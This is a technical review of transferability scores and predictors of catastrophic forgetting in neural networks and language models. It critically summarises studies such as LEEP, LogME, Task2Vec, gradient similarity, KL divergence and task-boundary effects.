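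Z is a matrix of the features of n examples, and n_c is the number of examples in class c. TransRate is high when the features are spread out overall but compact within each class. It works best when the classes vary along different directions. If the only feature is +1 for every example in one class and −1 for every example in the other, the two terms of the formula are equal and TransRate is 0, although a readout could separate the classes perfectly. The H-score for the same feature would be 1.

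TransRate can also help decide which layers to transfer, which LEEP can't do because it uses only the model's final outputs. The best choice of layers depends on how much data is available for the target task. When Huang and colleagues transferred a network from ImageNet to CIFAR-100, discarding the top three layers worked best with the full data set, but discarding just two was better with only 50 images per class.

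### Distances between data sets

Optimal transport measures how far apart two collections of points are by the cheapest way of moving one onto the other. The optimal transport dataset distance, which Alvarez-Melis and Fusi proposed in 2020, also takes the labels into account. It first computes the transport distance between each class in A and each class in B. The cost of moving an example (x, y) to (x′, y′) is then

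cost = ‖x − x′‖² + (distance between classes y and y′)²

and the squared distance between the data sets is the lowest possible average cost.

Suppose A and B have the same four examples, at 0, 1, 10 and 11, and A puts 0 and 1 in one class and 10 and 11 in the other. If B has the same classes, the distance is 0. If B instead groups 0 with 10 and 1 with 11, no point needs to move, but the squared distance is 45.5 because the classes differ. A distance computed from the inputs alone would be 0 in both cases.

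Finding the optimal transport plan for every pair of data sets takes a long time. Wasserstein task embedding (Liu and colleagues, 2025) speeds up the comparison by turning each labelled data set into a vector, which it does only once per data set. The straight-line distance between two vectors approximates a transport distance that takes labels into account.

Both distances need examples from A, but Fouquet and colleagues note that a pretrained model's training data is rarely available, which limits the use of such distances for choosing models.

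### Task2Vec and the direction of transfer

*Task2Vec* (Achille, Maji and colleagues, 2019) also turns each task into a vector, but the vector describes how much the task depends on each part of the same pretrained network. It retrains only the readout of a "probe" network pretrained on ImageNet, then measures how sensitive the predictions are to each weight in the earlier layers, using the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix, as elastic weight consolidation does. Averaging these values within each filter (a group of weights that detects one visual pattern) gives a vector F with one number per filter.

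The symmetric distance between two tasks is

d(A, B) = cosine distance between F_A / (F_A + F_B) and F_B / (F_A + F_B)

where the division is separate for each filter. With two filters, F_A = (4, 1) and F_B = (1, 4) become (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8), and the distance is 0.53.

Task2Vec vectors reflect both a task's images and its labels. Achille and colleagues tested this on clothing photographs with many labels each. A representation based only on the images put all the clothing tasks in one cluster, whereas Task2Vec put recognising jeans close to recognising denim and ripped clothes.

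A symmetric distance is the same from A to B as from B to A, but transfer isn't. In the NCE example, naming digits is perfect preparation for sorting them into odd and even, while the reverse is poor preparation. Achille and colleagues therefore give credit to source tasks that are complex:

d(A → B) = d(A, B) − 0.15 · d(A, trivial task)

The trivial task has nothing to learn, and a task's distance from it serves as a measure of complexity. To compare the two distances, Achille and colleagues used each to choose among "expert" networks trained on different tasks. The table shows how much the chosen expert's error exceeded that of the best available expert, on average.

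| Way of choosing a network | Species recognition | Mixed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 60% | 112% |
| Always the general ImageNet network | 30% | 76% |
| Nearest task, symmetric distance | 43% | 40% |
| Nearest task, adjusted for complexity | 10% | 29% |

On species recognition, choosing the most similar task worked less well than always using the general network. Achille and colleagues suggest that experts trained on very similar tasks were sometimes too narrow. They chose the weight of 0.15 because it worked best in their experiments, so the adjusted distance might do slightly worse on new tasks. However, they report that the best value hardly depended on the choice of tasks.

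The measures differ in what they need and in whether they take direction into account.

| Measure | What it compares | What it needs from A | Same in both directions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCE | A's labels and B's labels | Labels for the same images | No |
| LEEP | A's predicted classes and B's labels | Trained model | No |
| H-score, LogME, TransRate | A's features and B's labels | Trained model | No |
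| Optimal transport dataset distance, Wasserstein task embedding | Inputs and labels of both tasks | Data, or a vector computed from it | Yes |
| Task2Vec | Sensitivity of a probe network's filters | Data, or a vector computed from it | Yes, unless adjusted for complexity |

### From promising first tests to unstable rankings

The first tests of these scores were encouraging. Tran and colleagues tried NCE on 437 tasks from three image collections and reported a strong correlation with actual transfer. For transfer from ImageNet to CIFAR-100, LEEP's correlation with accuracy was up to 30% higher than the best competing score's. Huang and colleagues reported that TransRate did well with 32 models and 16 tasks.

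But the papers disagreed about which score was best. LEEP beat NCE in two papers and lost to it in a third. In *How stable are Transferability Metrics evaluations?*, Agostinelli, Pándy and colleagues (2022) looked for the cause by constructing 715,000 experiments, each a choice of source models, target data set and measure of success. For each experiment, they ranked five scores by how well the scores predicted accuracy after fine-tuning. They then changed one choice at a time and calculated the rank correlation between the old and new rankings, where 1 means the order stayed the same.

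| What changed | Choosing a source data set for image segmentation | Choosing an architecture for image classification |
|---|---|---|
| Target data set | 0.23 | 0.62 |
| Measure of success | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| Pool of source models | 0.60 | 0.80 |

Changing only the target data set reordered the scores almost completely in the segmentation experiments. LogME was the best score in 56% of these experiments and N-LEEP in 4%. When the task was to choose an architecture, N-LEEP was best in 73% of experiments and LogME in 17%. A paper that tested only a few combinations could therefore have found almost any score to be the best.

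The figures for the source pool probably make the scores look more stable than they are. Each pool in the segmentation experiments contained 11 models from the same set of 16, so any two pools shared at least six. The 715,000 experiments also provide much less independent evidence than their number suggests, because they all reused just 17 source models.

Agostinelli and colleagues then kept the source model fixed and ranked target tasks, each made of classes drawn at random from a larger data set. When the number of classes varied between tasks, that number alone predicted accuracy about as well as the best scores. The table gives the weighted Kendall's tau, averaged over four data sets.

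| Score | Number of classes varies | Number of classes fixed |
|---|---|---|
| LEEP | 0.88 | 0.42 |
| N-LEEP | 0.88 | 0.53 |
| LogME | −0.78 | 0.46 |
| H-score | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| Counting classes | 0.87 | – |

This weakens the original evidence for LEEP, because Nguyen, Hassner and colleagues tested it on 200 tasks, each with 2 to 100 randomly chosen CIFAR-100 classes. Much of LEEP's success there may have come from its scores varying with the number of classes, since tasks with more classes are harder.

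The negative figure for LogME probably has a similar cause. In a task with a hundred classes, each yes/no target is "no" 99% of the time, so a linear model can fit it closely by always predicting a value near zero. LogME therefore tends to rise with the number of classes, while accuracy falls. When the number of classes was fixed, LogME did about as well as LEEP.

### Evaluations from 2025 and 2026

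LogME did well in a study of surgical videos. In *Analysis of Transferability Estimation Metrics for Surgical Phase Recognition*, Singh, Li and Al Khalil (2025) ranked pretrained models by how well they could learn to recognise the stage of an operation, using 15 models for a set of chest operations and 12 for a set of hysterectomies. LogME's scores, averaged over subsets of frames, gave a weighted tau of about 0.83 on both sets. TransRate's was about −0.19, so it tended to rank the better models lower. The H-score's was 0.37 on the chest operations and −0.20 on the hysterectomies.

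Most of LogME's success depended on a few excellent models. When Singh, Li and Al Khalil removed the best three from the chest operations, tau fell from 0.84 to 0.24, and removing the worst three as well brought it to −0.07. On the hysterectomies, removing only the best model lowered tau to 0.36. LogME could pick out clearly better models but could not rank models of similar quality.

When Fouquet and colleagues adapted these scores to object detection, TransRate's correlation with performance was −0.68 on one collection of real data sets and 0.43 on another. Because the sign changes, reversing TransRate's ranking would not fix it.

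In *Robustness of transferability estimation metrics for medical imaging*, Claßen, Sourget and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned copies of one small network, pretrained on different image collections, for eight medical tasks. They found that seven scores, including LEEP, H-score and LogME, agreed little with the true rankings of the fine-tuned networks. The scores' rankings also depended on which images were sampled. Using random samples of about 27 breast ultrasound images, 5% of the dataset, LogME ranked a network pretrained on blood cell images first for some samples and last for another.

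Some of this instability came from the true rankings. On the full set of ultrasound images, a network pretrained on pathology slides came second or eleventh out of twelve, depending on whether Claßen and colleagues measured accuracy or AUROC, which is less sensitive to unequal class sizes. On the blood-cell task, every network had an AUROC between 0.997 and 0.999, so predicting their order would be close to guessing. But their accuracy on the same task ranged from 0.90 to 0.97, and the scores agreed poorly with the accuracy rankings too, so near-ties can't explain all the failures.

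The scores also don't indicate whether transfer is worth doing. On three of the medical tasks, networks trained only on the target task slightly outperformed every fine-tuned network, but choosing by transferability score would still have led to a fine-tuned one.

*Benchmarking Transferability* (2025) notes that most scores assume fine-tuning updates every weight, so they may lead to poor model choices when people adapt models in other ways.

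### Language models

The evidence for language models is thinner and has the same problem as the image benchmarks, where a fixed list of models beat every score. Singh and colleagues reprint LogME's original results on six language-understanding tasks. LogME ranked the models perfectly on three of them and had a weighted tau of 0.53 to 0.68 on the others. But RoBERTa was the most accurate model on all six, so always choosing RoBERTa would have picked the best model without any score.

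Four of the tasks had only four candidate models each. One fixed ranking of the models, used for all four tasks, would have been perfect on two and swapped a single neighbouring pair on each of the other two. LogME's ranking was perfect on three and scored 0.53 on the fourth, so these results are weak evidence that it can match models to tasks.

Task vectors have helped in choosing an intermediate task, which a model trains on before the target task. In *Fishers for Free?* (2025), vectors based on Fisher information ranked the best intermediate data set higher than ranking by size did, and size is a strong baseline for this problem. An approximation that needs less computation, because it reuses squared gradients the training algorithm has already stored, did better still.

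Newer methods for choosing language models move away from such scores. *LENSLLM* (2025) covers seven model families and predicts how a model's test loss will change as it trains on more data. These predictions need results from fine-tuning on smaller samples, so they take more compute than a single pass through the data. *ModelLens* (2026) argues that even one pass per candidate takes too much compute when there are tens of thousands of models.

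### Do these scores predict forgetting?

The measures in this section shouldn't predict forgetting in a network with one shared readout, because none of them changes if you swap the names of B's two classes. In the LEEP example, calling the dogs "truck" and the trucks "dog" still gives −0.39. The optimal transport dataset distance between a dataset and a copy with swapped labels is 0.

This makes sense for transfer, because B gets a new readout that can learn either naming. But when the tasks share a readout, as in the smallest case, identical inputs with opposite labels cause the most forgetting. A distance that ignores labels altogether can't detect this conflict either.

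The objection doesn't apply to networks with separate heads, which Nguyen, Achille and colleagues (2019) used to test Task2Vec in *Toward Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning*. Each task was to distinguish two handwritten digits or two CIFAR-10 classes. They made 120 random sequences of five tasks from each data set and trained networks on them using either synaptic intelligence, which limits forgetting by penalising changes to important weights, or variational continual learning, a Bayesian method with the same aim. On the digits, they also tried variational continual learning with some stored examples.

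They calculated two properties of each sequence. Total complexity is the sum of the tasks' distances from the trivial task, and heterogeneity is the sum of the distances between neighbouring tasks. Because difficult tasks might also be more dissimilar, they tested heterogeneity again on 120 orderings of the same five tasks. The table shows the correlations with the average error at the end of training.

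| Property | CIFAR-10, synaptic intelligence | CIFAR-10, variational | Digits, all methods and network sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total complexity | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.05 to 0.41 |
| Heterogeneity, random tasks | 0.30 | 0.21 | −0.01 to 0.18 |
| Heterogeneity, same tasks reordered | −0.25 | −0.17 | −0.26 to 0.05 |

The strong correlation between task complexity and final error is weak evidence about forgetting, because final error also depends on how hard the tasks are. Even a network that forgot nothing would have a higher error on harder tasks.

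With difficulty held constant, larger differences between neighbouring tasks were associated with slightly lower error in some of the tests. Nguyen, Achille and colleagues take this as evidence that dissimilar tasks can help continual learning. The effect is small, since a correlation of −0.25 accounts for about 6% of the variation in error. Five tasks have exactly 120 possible orders, so each data set's result comes from a single set of five tasks and might not hold for another. The distance is also symmetric, so a sequence and its reverse have the same heterogeneity even if they lead to different amounts of forgetting.

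Nguyen, Achille and colleagues examined two CIFAR-10 sequences in detail and found effects that the measure misses. Under the variational method, learning cats versus trucks raised the error on the task just before it (planes versus deer) but lowered the error on an older one (birds versus trucks). Distances between neighbouring tasks can't capture this kind of improvement. Under synaptic intelligence, forgetting wasn't severe in the less heterogeneous sequence, but its final error was higher because the network had learned the last three tasks less well initially.

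Liu and colleagues report that distances from Wasserstein task embedding correlate significantly with both forward and backward transfer on image tasks. Backward transfer is more directly related to forgetting than final error is. But a significant correlation doesn't show how accurately the distance would rank new pairs of tasks, and the distance would still treat two tasks as identical if they differed only in swapped labels.

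*Exploiting Task Relationships for Continual Learning Using Transferability-Aware Task Embeddings* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) builds the H-score into a continual learner. One network generates the weights of another from a short vector that describes the current task. When a new task arrives, the system regenerates the network for each earlier task, runs it on the new data and computes its H-score. It then guides the new task's vector towards the vectors of the earlier tasks whose features have the highest H-scores.

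The H-score is practical here because it requires no old data. Wu and colleagues report good results on shuffled digits, CIFAR and ImageNet-R. However, their system also penalizes changes to the weights it generates for earlier tasks, so low forgetting wouldn't show that the H-score had predicted where forgetting would occur.

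## Predicting what a language model will forget

A large language model uses the same output layer for every task. The layer assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), so new training can directly overwrite old answers, as in any single-head network. Transferability scores can't detect this damage, and computing conflict requires the earlier task's examples and labels. For a language model, the earlier task is everything in its training data, which is huge and often secret. Researchers therefore usually take a sample of what the model can do now, such as questions it answers correctly, and try to predict which ones it will get wrong after new training.

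### Opposing gradients

The loss on a question is low when the model gives the correct answer a high probability. The gradient of the loss lists how much the loss would rise per small increase in each weight. Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Parameter Learning*, define gradient similarity, S, as the dot product of the loss gradients for old and new material. For one small training step of size η on the new material,

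change in loss on the old material ≈ −η · S

A small training step on the new material lowers the loss on the old material if S, the dot product of the old and new gradients, is positive, and raises it if S is negative. Suppose a model has two weights, the old gradient is (2, 1) and the new one is (−2, 1). Then S = (2)(−2) + (1)(1) = −3, so a step size of 0.01 raises the old loss by about 0.03.

The loss gradient for an example is roughly its error times the gradient of the output, so S depends on both the overlap between two examples and the errors on them. This makes S sensitive to conflicting answers, but it can still fail to predict any forgetting. In the simplest case, the model fits task A exactly before training on B begins. The error on A is then zero, so S is zero too, even if training on opposite labels in B will raise the squared error on A to 4. Language models mostly avoid this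 problem because they never give the correct answer a probability of exactly 1.

Yang and colleagues tested five Qwen and Llama models, with 1 to 7 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions from four benchmarks. They trained each model on the questions it got wrong, then checked which of its previously correct answers had become wrong. To test the formula, they took the old questions with a negative S and compared the third with the most negative values to the third with values closest to zero.

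The group labels are confusing because "Sim" is the group with the most strongly opposed gradients and "Dissim" is the one with the weakest opposition. So the high forgetting in the "Sim" group doesn't mean that models forget the questions most similar to the new ones. The table gives the share of each group that the model forgot.

| Model and benchmark | Weakest opposition ("Dissim") | Strongest opposition ("Sim") |
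|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 1.4% | 48.9% |
| Qwen 7B, MMLU | 0.9% | 36.0% |
| Qwen 1.5B, MedQA (medical questions) | 20.6% | 62.8% |
| Llama 1B, ARC-C (school science) | 6.6% | 100% |
| Llama 3B, MedQA | 11.1% | 12.6% |

The last row is the only one of the twenty combinations without a clear difference. The sign of S alone would have been almost useless for predicting forgetting, at least for Qwen 1.5B on MMLU. The group sizes imply that about 840 of the roughly 880 old questions had a negative S, but the model forgot only 188. Of these, 137 were in the group with the strongest opposition and four in the group with the weakest.

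Some of this success may come from differences in the model's confidence. S is a dot product, so it grows with the length of the old question's gradient, which tends to be longer when the model is less sure of its answer. The "Sim" group may therefore contain many questions that the model barely got right and could get wrong after almost any change to its weights. Comparing S with a ranking by confidence alone would show how much the direction of the gradients adds to the prediction.

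A second experiment gives better evidence that opposing gradients cause forgetting. Yang and colleagues froze every weight for which the old and new gradients had opposite signs, usually between half and three quarters of all weights. In the two-weight example, this would freeze the first weight and leave only the helpful change to the second. Qwen 1.5B learned 168 new MMLU questions with or without freezing, but it forgot 188 old ones without freezing and none with it. However, the method chose which weights to freeze using gradients from the same old questions it was scored on.

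### From one step to a whole run

The formula for S describes one small step, while fine-tuning takes many. In *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, Su and Zhang (2026) tested whether such local measurements can predict the result of a whole run. They tracked 64 facts at a time in models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, usually over runs of 40 steps. A fact's margin is the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of the most probable wrong answer. They counted a fact as forgotten if its margin fell below zero at any check during the run.

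Su and Zhang trained the model once on the new data as a reference run. They then repeated parts of this run with small nudges to the weights in eight directions and recorded how each nudge changed the margins. A linear model built from these measurements predicted the effects of new nudges with correlations of 0.974 to 0.998 at the standard learning rate. But five predictions of forgetting based on this linear model failed on new data. In the smallest model, forgetting a fact took a weight change about 18 times larger than any they had used to check the linear model.

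They therefore turned to a more modest goal, an upper limit on the probability that a run makes the model forget a given fact:

probability of forgetting ≤ exp[ −(a − R)² / (2V + 2c(a − R)/3) ]

Here a is roughly the fact's lowest margin during the reference run, V is the estimated variance of the margin between runs, and c is the most that chance can add in one step. R measures how much the effect of a nudge changes during the run. For example, if a = 1 and V = c = 0.05, the limit is 0.006 when R = 0.2 and 0.44 when R = 0.7. If R is at least as large as a, the formula gives no limit.

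The limit is proven only for the linear model, so Su and Zhang tested it on real training runs in 112 conditions. It certified 24% of the facts as having less than a 5% chance of being lost, and the models forgot none of these in 34,256 checks. A version that ignored R certified 81%, but it underestimated the risk for 34 facts in 14 of the conditions. R was at least as large as a for all 34. Most facts with such a large R survived, so a large R indicates risk but doesn't reliably predict forgetting.

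The margin alone is enough for much of this success. In the 71 conditions that Su and Zhang ran as new tests, a rule that certified every fact with a large enough margin in the reference run also never failed. It certified 12% of the facts, while the full formula certified 19% but typically took as much computation as 38 training runs. Both rules require a reference run on the new data, so neither can predict forgetting before any training on that data.

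Ranking old examples by their risk of being forgotten is less demanding than limiting a probability. Jin and Ren (2025), in *Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-Rank Example Associations*, rank them using what Su and Zhang describe as low-rank associations between tasks and examples. These associations can be shown in a table with a row for each new task, a column for each old example, and the amount of forgetting in each cell. The table has low rank if a few patterns can reproduce it.

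In the simplest case, a rank-one matrix, each cell is the task's harmfulness times the example's fragility. If three examples have fragilities of 1, 2 and 5, and a new task raises the loss on the first by 0.3, it should raise the loss on the others by 0.6 and 1.5. We can then estimate the rest by checking only a few examples.

Similarity between particular tasks and examples can help predict forgetting only if the table's rank is greater than one. In a rank-one table, every harmful task damages the old examples in the same order, regardless of which examples it resembles.

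### Distance between representations

Comparing whole tasks takes less computation than comparing individual questions. In *Taming the Implicit*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model that handles text and images on eight tasks in sequence, including remote sensing, medicine, finance and maths. They ran 500 examples of each task through a frozen copy of the model and averaged the representations. The distance between two tasks was 1 minus the cosine between their averages. For each new task, they measured how much the model's performance on the most distant earlier task dropped during training.

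Across the seven stages in which the model had an earlier task to forget, distance and forgetting had a correlation of 0.784 (p = 0.037). This result depended on one observation, the forgetting of remote sensing during maths training, which had both the largest distance and the largest drop. Without it, the correlation was 0.179 (p = 0.735). With only six points left, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.7 to 0.9, which is too wide a range to show whether distance and forgetting are related.

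Liu and colleagues conclude that distance is most useful for spotting extreme cases and doesn't explain a stage's average forgetting. They use only the most distant earlier task at each stage, which leaves out most of the similar pairs. Like other distances between average features, this one does not measure whether the tasks need compatible answers.

Researchers have also tested whether representation similarity predicts the loss of safe behaviour. Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, but later fine-tuning can weaken this behaviour even when the new data are harmless. In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) trained copies of the same model on different sets of safety examples. Some copies learned from the examples whose representations were most similar to a later fine-tuning data set, and others from the least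 similar examples or a random selection. After fine-tuning, they measured how often each copy responded unsafely to a standard set of harmful requests.

Safety training usually held up less well when it resembled the later fine-tuning data. The gap between the most and least similar selections was about ten percentage points in some comparisons, but it was often much smaller and in a few cases reversed. Similarity doesn't explain the whole gap. In one of the ten-point cases, the copies with the more similar safety training were already about six points less safe, on average, before fine-tuning. The amount of safety data also mattered, since copies trained on the full set generally stayed safer than those trained on any selection.

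Conflict is one possible explanation, because safety examples train the model to refuse while most fine-tuning data train it to help. Hsiung and colleagues suggest instead that safety training on a narrow range of examples is fragile. The most similar examples may well be the least varied too, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

### How far the outputs move

The same pair of tasks can cause very different amounts of forgetting, depending on how the model learns. When Liu and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given answers, the model lost an average of 39.4 points on earlier tasks after the maths stage. With GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that rewards the better of the model's own answers, it lost 5.8 points, although the distances between the tasks were the same.

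Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, explain this difference by how far training shifts the model's outputs on the new task. They measure the shift with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = average over inputs x of Σ π₀(y|x) · ln[ π₀(y|x) / π(y|x) ]

The sum is over the possible outputs y. Each output has probability π₀ before training on the new task and π afterwards.

Shenfeld and colleagues tested the idea on a task with many correct solutions. A network sees a handwritten digit and has to name any even digit if the one shown is even, or any odd digit if it is odd, so 8 is a correct answer for a picture of a 4. The table shows invented probabilities for that picture.

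| Answer | Before training | After training, network 1 | After training, network 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.495 | 0.98 |
| 8 | 0.40 | 0.495 | 0.01 |
| 9 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| KL divergence | – | 0.43 | 1.72 |

Both networks give a correct answer 99% of the time, but the second has moved four times as far from its starting point because it also learned an arbitrary preference for 4 over 8. Training on supervised labels can force a network to learn such a preference. Reinforcement learning rewards any correct answer and starts from those the model already gives, so the model tends to stay closer to its starting point.

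Shenfeld and colleagues first trained a network on a digit task and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, together, then on the digits alone. They fitted a quadratic curve relating its forgetting of the clothing pictures to each of several measures of change.

| Measure of change | Share of variation in forgetting explained |
|---|---|
| KL divergence on the new task | 96% |
| KL divergence with π₀ and π swapped | 93% |
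| Change in hidden activity | 52 to 55% |
| Change in weights, three versions | 34 to 58% |

When a network was trained with supervision on the correct labels calculated to shift its outputs least, it forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning. This is good evidence that the size of the shift matters more than the type of training. For a 3-billion-parameter language model trained on maths, chemistry or tool use, KL divergence, which measures this shift, explained 71% of the variation in forgetting.

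But KL divergence can't be measured before training, so developers can't use it to predict forgetting in advance. Shenfeld and colleagues call it a predictor because it tracks forgetting without any data from the old tasks, and developers can monitor it during a run. It is also a single number for the whole model, so it doesn't show which abilities will suffer. The digit experiment used the same two tasks throughout, so it shows why some training methods cause more forgetting than others, but not which tasks interfere with each other.

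The relation between KL divergence and forgetting is weaker when models, methods and data sets all vary. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.52, which corresponds to about 27% of the variation in forgetting, and a larger divergence didn't always mean more forgetting.

In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026) found that the relation could reverse. They used several methods to train models on either invented news articles or biomedical documents, then measured how much of their instruction-following and maths ability the models lost. The table shows the correlation between forgetting and KL divergence on the training documents.

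| Model | Training documents | Instruction following | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | News | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Biomedical | −0.54 | 0.39 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | News | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Biomedical | −0.55 | −0.40 |

Each correlation comes from only six data points, so it would have to be above about 0.81 or below about −0.81 to reach the usual threshold for statistical significance. None of these eight is clearly different from zero. The results give no support for using KL divergence in this setting, but they don't refute Shenfeld and colleagues. KL divergence may predict poorly here because a model can't learn new facts without changing its outputs on the documents that contain them. That change adds to the KL divergence but may do no harm.

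### What the model learned last

A more practical predictor in the same study doesn't compare tasks at all. Companies first pretrain a language model on a large body of text, then post-train it to follow instructions and solve problems. Padmanabhan and colleagues compared how much each ability had improved during post-training with how much it declined during later fine-tuning. These are the scores for Qwen 2.5 7B, with fine-tuning on the news articles:

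| Ability | After pretraining | After post-training | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 57.2 | 80.7 | 65.8 |
| Maths | 27.4 | 49.9 | 24.5 |
| Programming | 56.1 | 78.7 | 69.5 |
| Multistep reasoning about stories | 38.1 | 39.8 | 40.7 |

Across seven benchmarks, the correlation between the gain from post-training and the later loss from fine-tuning was 0.83 for this model, 0.94 and 0.98 for two others, and 0.56 for a fourth. Both are calculated from the score after post-training, so any error in that score inflates the correlation. But error is unlikely to explain most of the correlation, because the largest gains were more than 20 points. Developers can calculate the gains before fine-tuning if they still have the pretrained model.

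How much a model forgets about a subject also depends on when it first trains on that subject. Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026), in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, tested whether early exposure to a subject protects what a model later learns about it. They pretrained small language models on web text mixed with varying amounts of text about music. They then trained every model on the music text until it stopped improving, and finally on text about chemistry. The models did almost equally well on music before the chemistry training, but afterward those pretrained on more of the music text had kept more of what they learned.

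The models that saw music early had also seen more of it in total, so a second experiment gave every model one pass through the music text. Moving part of that text into pretraining made music performance worse right after the music stage but better after the chemistry stage. Every model saw the same music and chemistry texts, so no similarity measure computed from the two data sets alone could have predicted the difference. In this experiment, music performance right after the music stage would also have predicted the wrong ranking after the chemistry stage.

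The amount of pretraining has a similar effect. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, trained small models mainly on English and then fine-tuned them on Spanish, with a penalty for changing their predictions on earlier text. A model pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter could learn Spanish without getting worse at English. A model of the same size pretrained on 17,000 tokens per parameter had little capacity left, and every improvement in its Spanish made its English worse. This agrees with Goldfarb's result for linear models, in which spare weights strongly affect how much an unrelated task interferes. A lower learning rate during fine-tuning also reduced forgetting, even though the similarity between the two languages was unchanged.

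### Suppressed or erased

Most of these studies count an ability as forgotten when the model stops showing it, but the underlying knowledge can last much longer. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, trained transformers on an artificial grammar. In one version, each symbol could expand in six ways, and the fine-tuning text used only three of them. The models soon stopped producing the other three expansions, but could still interpret them in text for orders of magnitude more training steps. A model trained on two languages and then fine-tuned on one behaved similarly.

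The two losses have different causes. The model stops using a deleted rule because the new data differ from the old, and it stops sooner when the rule is more strongly correlated with the next token. In the grammar with three remaining expansions, rules at the highest of four levels took about five times as long to disappear from the output as those at the lowest. The second loss, of the knowledge itself, comes from random drift in the weights, which continues long after the model has learned the new data. Halving the learning rate doubles the time to the first loss but quadruples the time to the second. Similarity between data sets may therefore help predict when a model stops using a skill, but is less likely to predict when it loses the underlying knowledge.

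### Several tasks in one prompt

Tasks can interfere without any change to the model's weights. Language models can learn a task from examples in their prompt, and a long prompt may contain examples of several tasks. *Understanding Generalization and Forgetting in In-Context Continual Learning* (Li, Ding and Hu, 2026) studies this in a one-layer transformer with a simplified form of attention, the mechanism that combines information from different parts of the prompt. Each task is a linear regression with its own true weights w. The model doesn't separate the tasks, so in effect it estimates one set of regression weights from all the examples so far.

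With many examples per task and standardised inputs, the squared error on task t comes down to

‖ (w₁ + … + w_t)/t − w_t ‖²

For two tasks, this error is D/4, where D is again the squared distance between their true weights. If both sets of weights have length 1, the error is 0 for identical tasks, 0.5 for perpendicular ones and 1 for opposite ones. Opposite rules cancel out, so the model does no better than if it always answered zero. After ten tasks with the opposite rule, the error on the next task is 3.3.

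More examples per task don't reduce this error, but they do reduce the random error in the estimate, as do examples from earlier tasks. An earlier task therefore helps if its examples reduce the random error by more than the mismatch between the tasks adds. In the full formula, with nine input dimensions and ten examples per task, one earlier task helps the next if the cosine between their true weights is above about 0.17. With 100 examples per task, the cosine has to be above about 0.90, so two tasks that help each other in a short prompt can interfere in a long one.

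Li and colleagues summarize their results by saying that later tasks disturb an earlier one more when they are similar to it. This is hard to reconcile with the averaging formula, because repeating a task with the same rule leaves the average unchanged. The theory probably also overstates interference in full-size language models, which have many layers and can use instructions or headings in the prompt to tell tasks apart.

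## How task boundaries, order and the learner change the measured similarity

The measures described so far start from a pair of tasks, but data rarely arrive already divided into tasks. A year of network traffic or a robot's working day has no built-in boundaries, so someone has to decide where one task ends and the next begins. Korte and colleagues argue that this decision, the order of the tasks and the state of the learner all affect both how similar the tasks are and how much a network appears to forget.

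### Stream, cut and learner

They start with the stream, which is the data in the order the learner receives it. At this level, similarity is a distance between any two moments in the stream, and it doesn't require tasks or a network.

A researcher then cuts the stream into tasks, which can be compared as wholes. Suppose the stream is ten years of daily temperatures. If each task is a calendar year, neighbouring tasks are almost identical. If each task is a season, neighbouring tasks differ and tasks four apart are nearly the same. The temperatures are the same in both cases, so the similarity of neighbouring tasks depends on how the researcher cuts the stream.

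A third kind of similarity is measured by the distance between two tasks in a network's features or outputs. This distance depends on what the network has already learned, as in the experiments by Ramasesh and colleagues.

Korte and colleagues conclude that a result about similarity at one level may not hold at another. Forgetting depends on the stream, where it is divided into tasks, what the learner has access to (such as the identity of the current task) and the learner's current state. That state depends on the earlier stream, so two studies that use the same data and boundaries but a different order test learners in different states on any given task.

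If a network ignores task boundaries during training, moving a boundary should change its forgetting score but none of its answers. The invented figures below are for a network that trains on three equal blocks of data in turn.

| | After block 1 | After block 2 | After block 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on block 1 | 90% | 70% | 60% |
| Accuracy on block 2 | – | 90% | 80% |

The same network can have different forgetting scores depending on how its training blocks are grouped into tasks. If each block is a task, the network loses 30 points of accuracy on the first and 10 on the second, so average forgetting is 20 points. If blocks 1 and 2 together form one task, accuracy on that task is 80% when it ends and 70% after block 3, so forgetting is 10 points.

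Many methods use task boundaries during training, so moving a boundary also changes what the network learns. At each boundary, a multi-head network switches heads, and elastic weight consolidation recalculates which weights are important. With replay, the position of a boundary can determine which old examples the network trains on again.

### One trajectory, 5, 10 or 50 tasks

Korte and colleagues illustrate the argument with a teacher-student model in which the teacher's weights move gradually along a fixed path. They sampled the teacher at 5, 10 or 50 points along the path and treated each point as a task. The student always trained on 10,000 examples in total, so each task had 2,000, 1,000 or 200. After training, they measured the student's error on every task.

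Dividing the path more finely made the final error depend more strongly on how similar each part was to the last task. The student did better on similar parts, even if it had learned them much earlier, and worse on dissimilar ones. Reversing the order of the 50 tasks reversed the pattern of errors. Shuffling the tasks removed any link between a task's place on the path and how well the student retained it. Making the teacher travel further, so that the tasks were less alike overall, increased the final error.

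These results show that the three choices matter, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the boundaries. Increasing the number of tasks from five to fifty also changes the data, because the student trains on examples from fifty versions of the teacher instead of five. The score is also the final error, not the rise in error since the student learned the task, so it includes error on anything the student never learned well.

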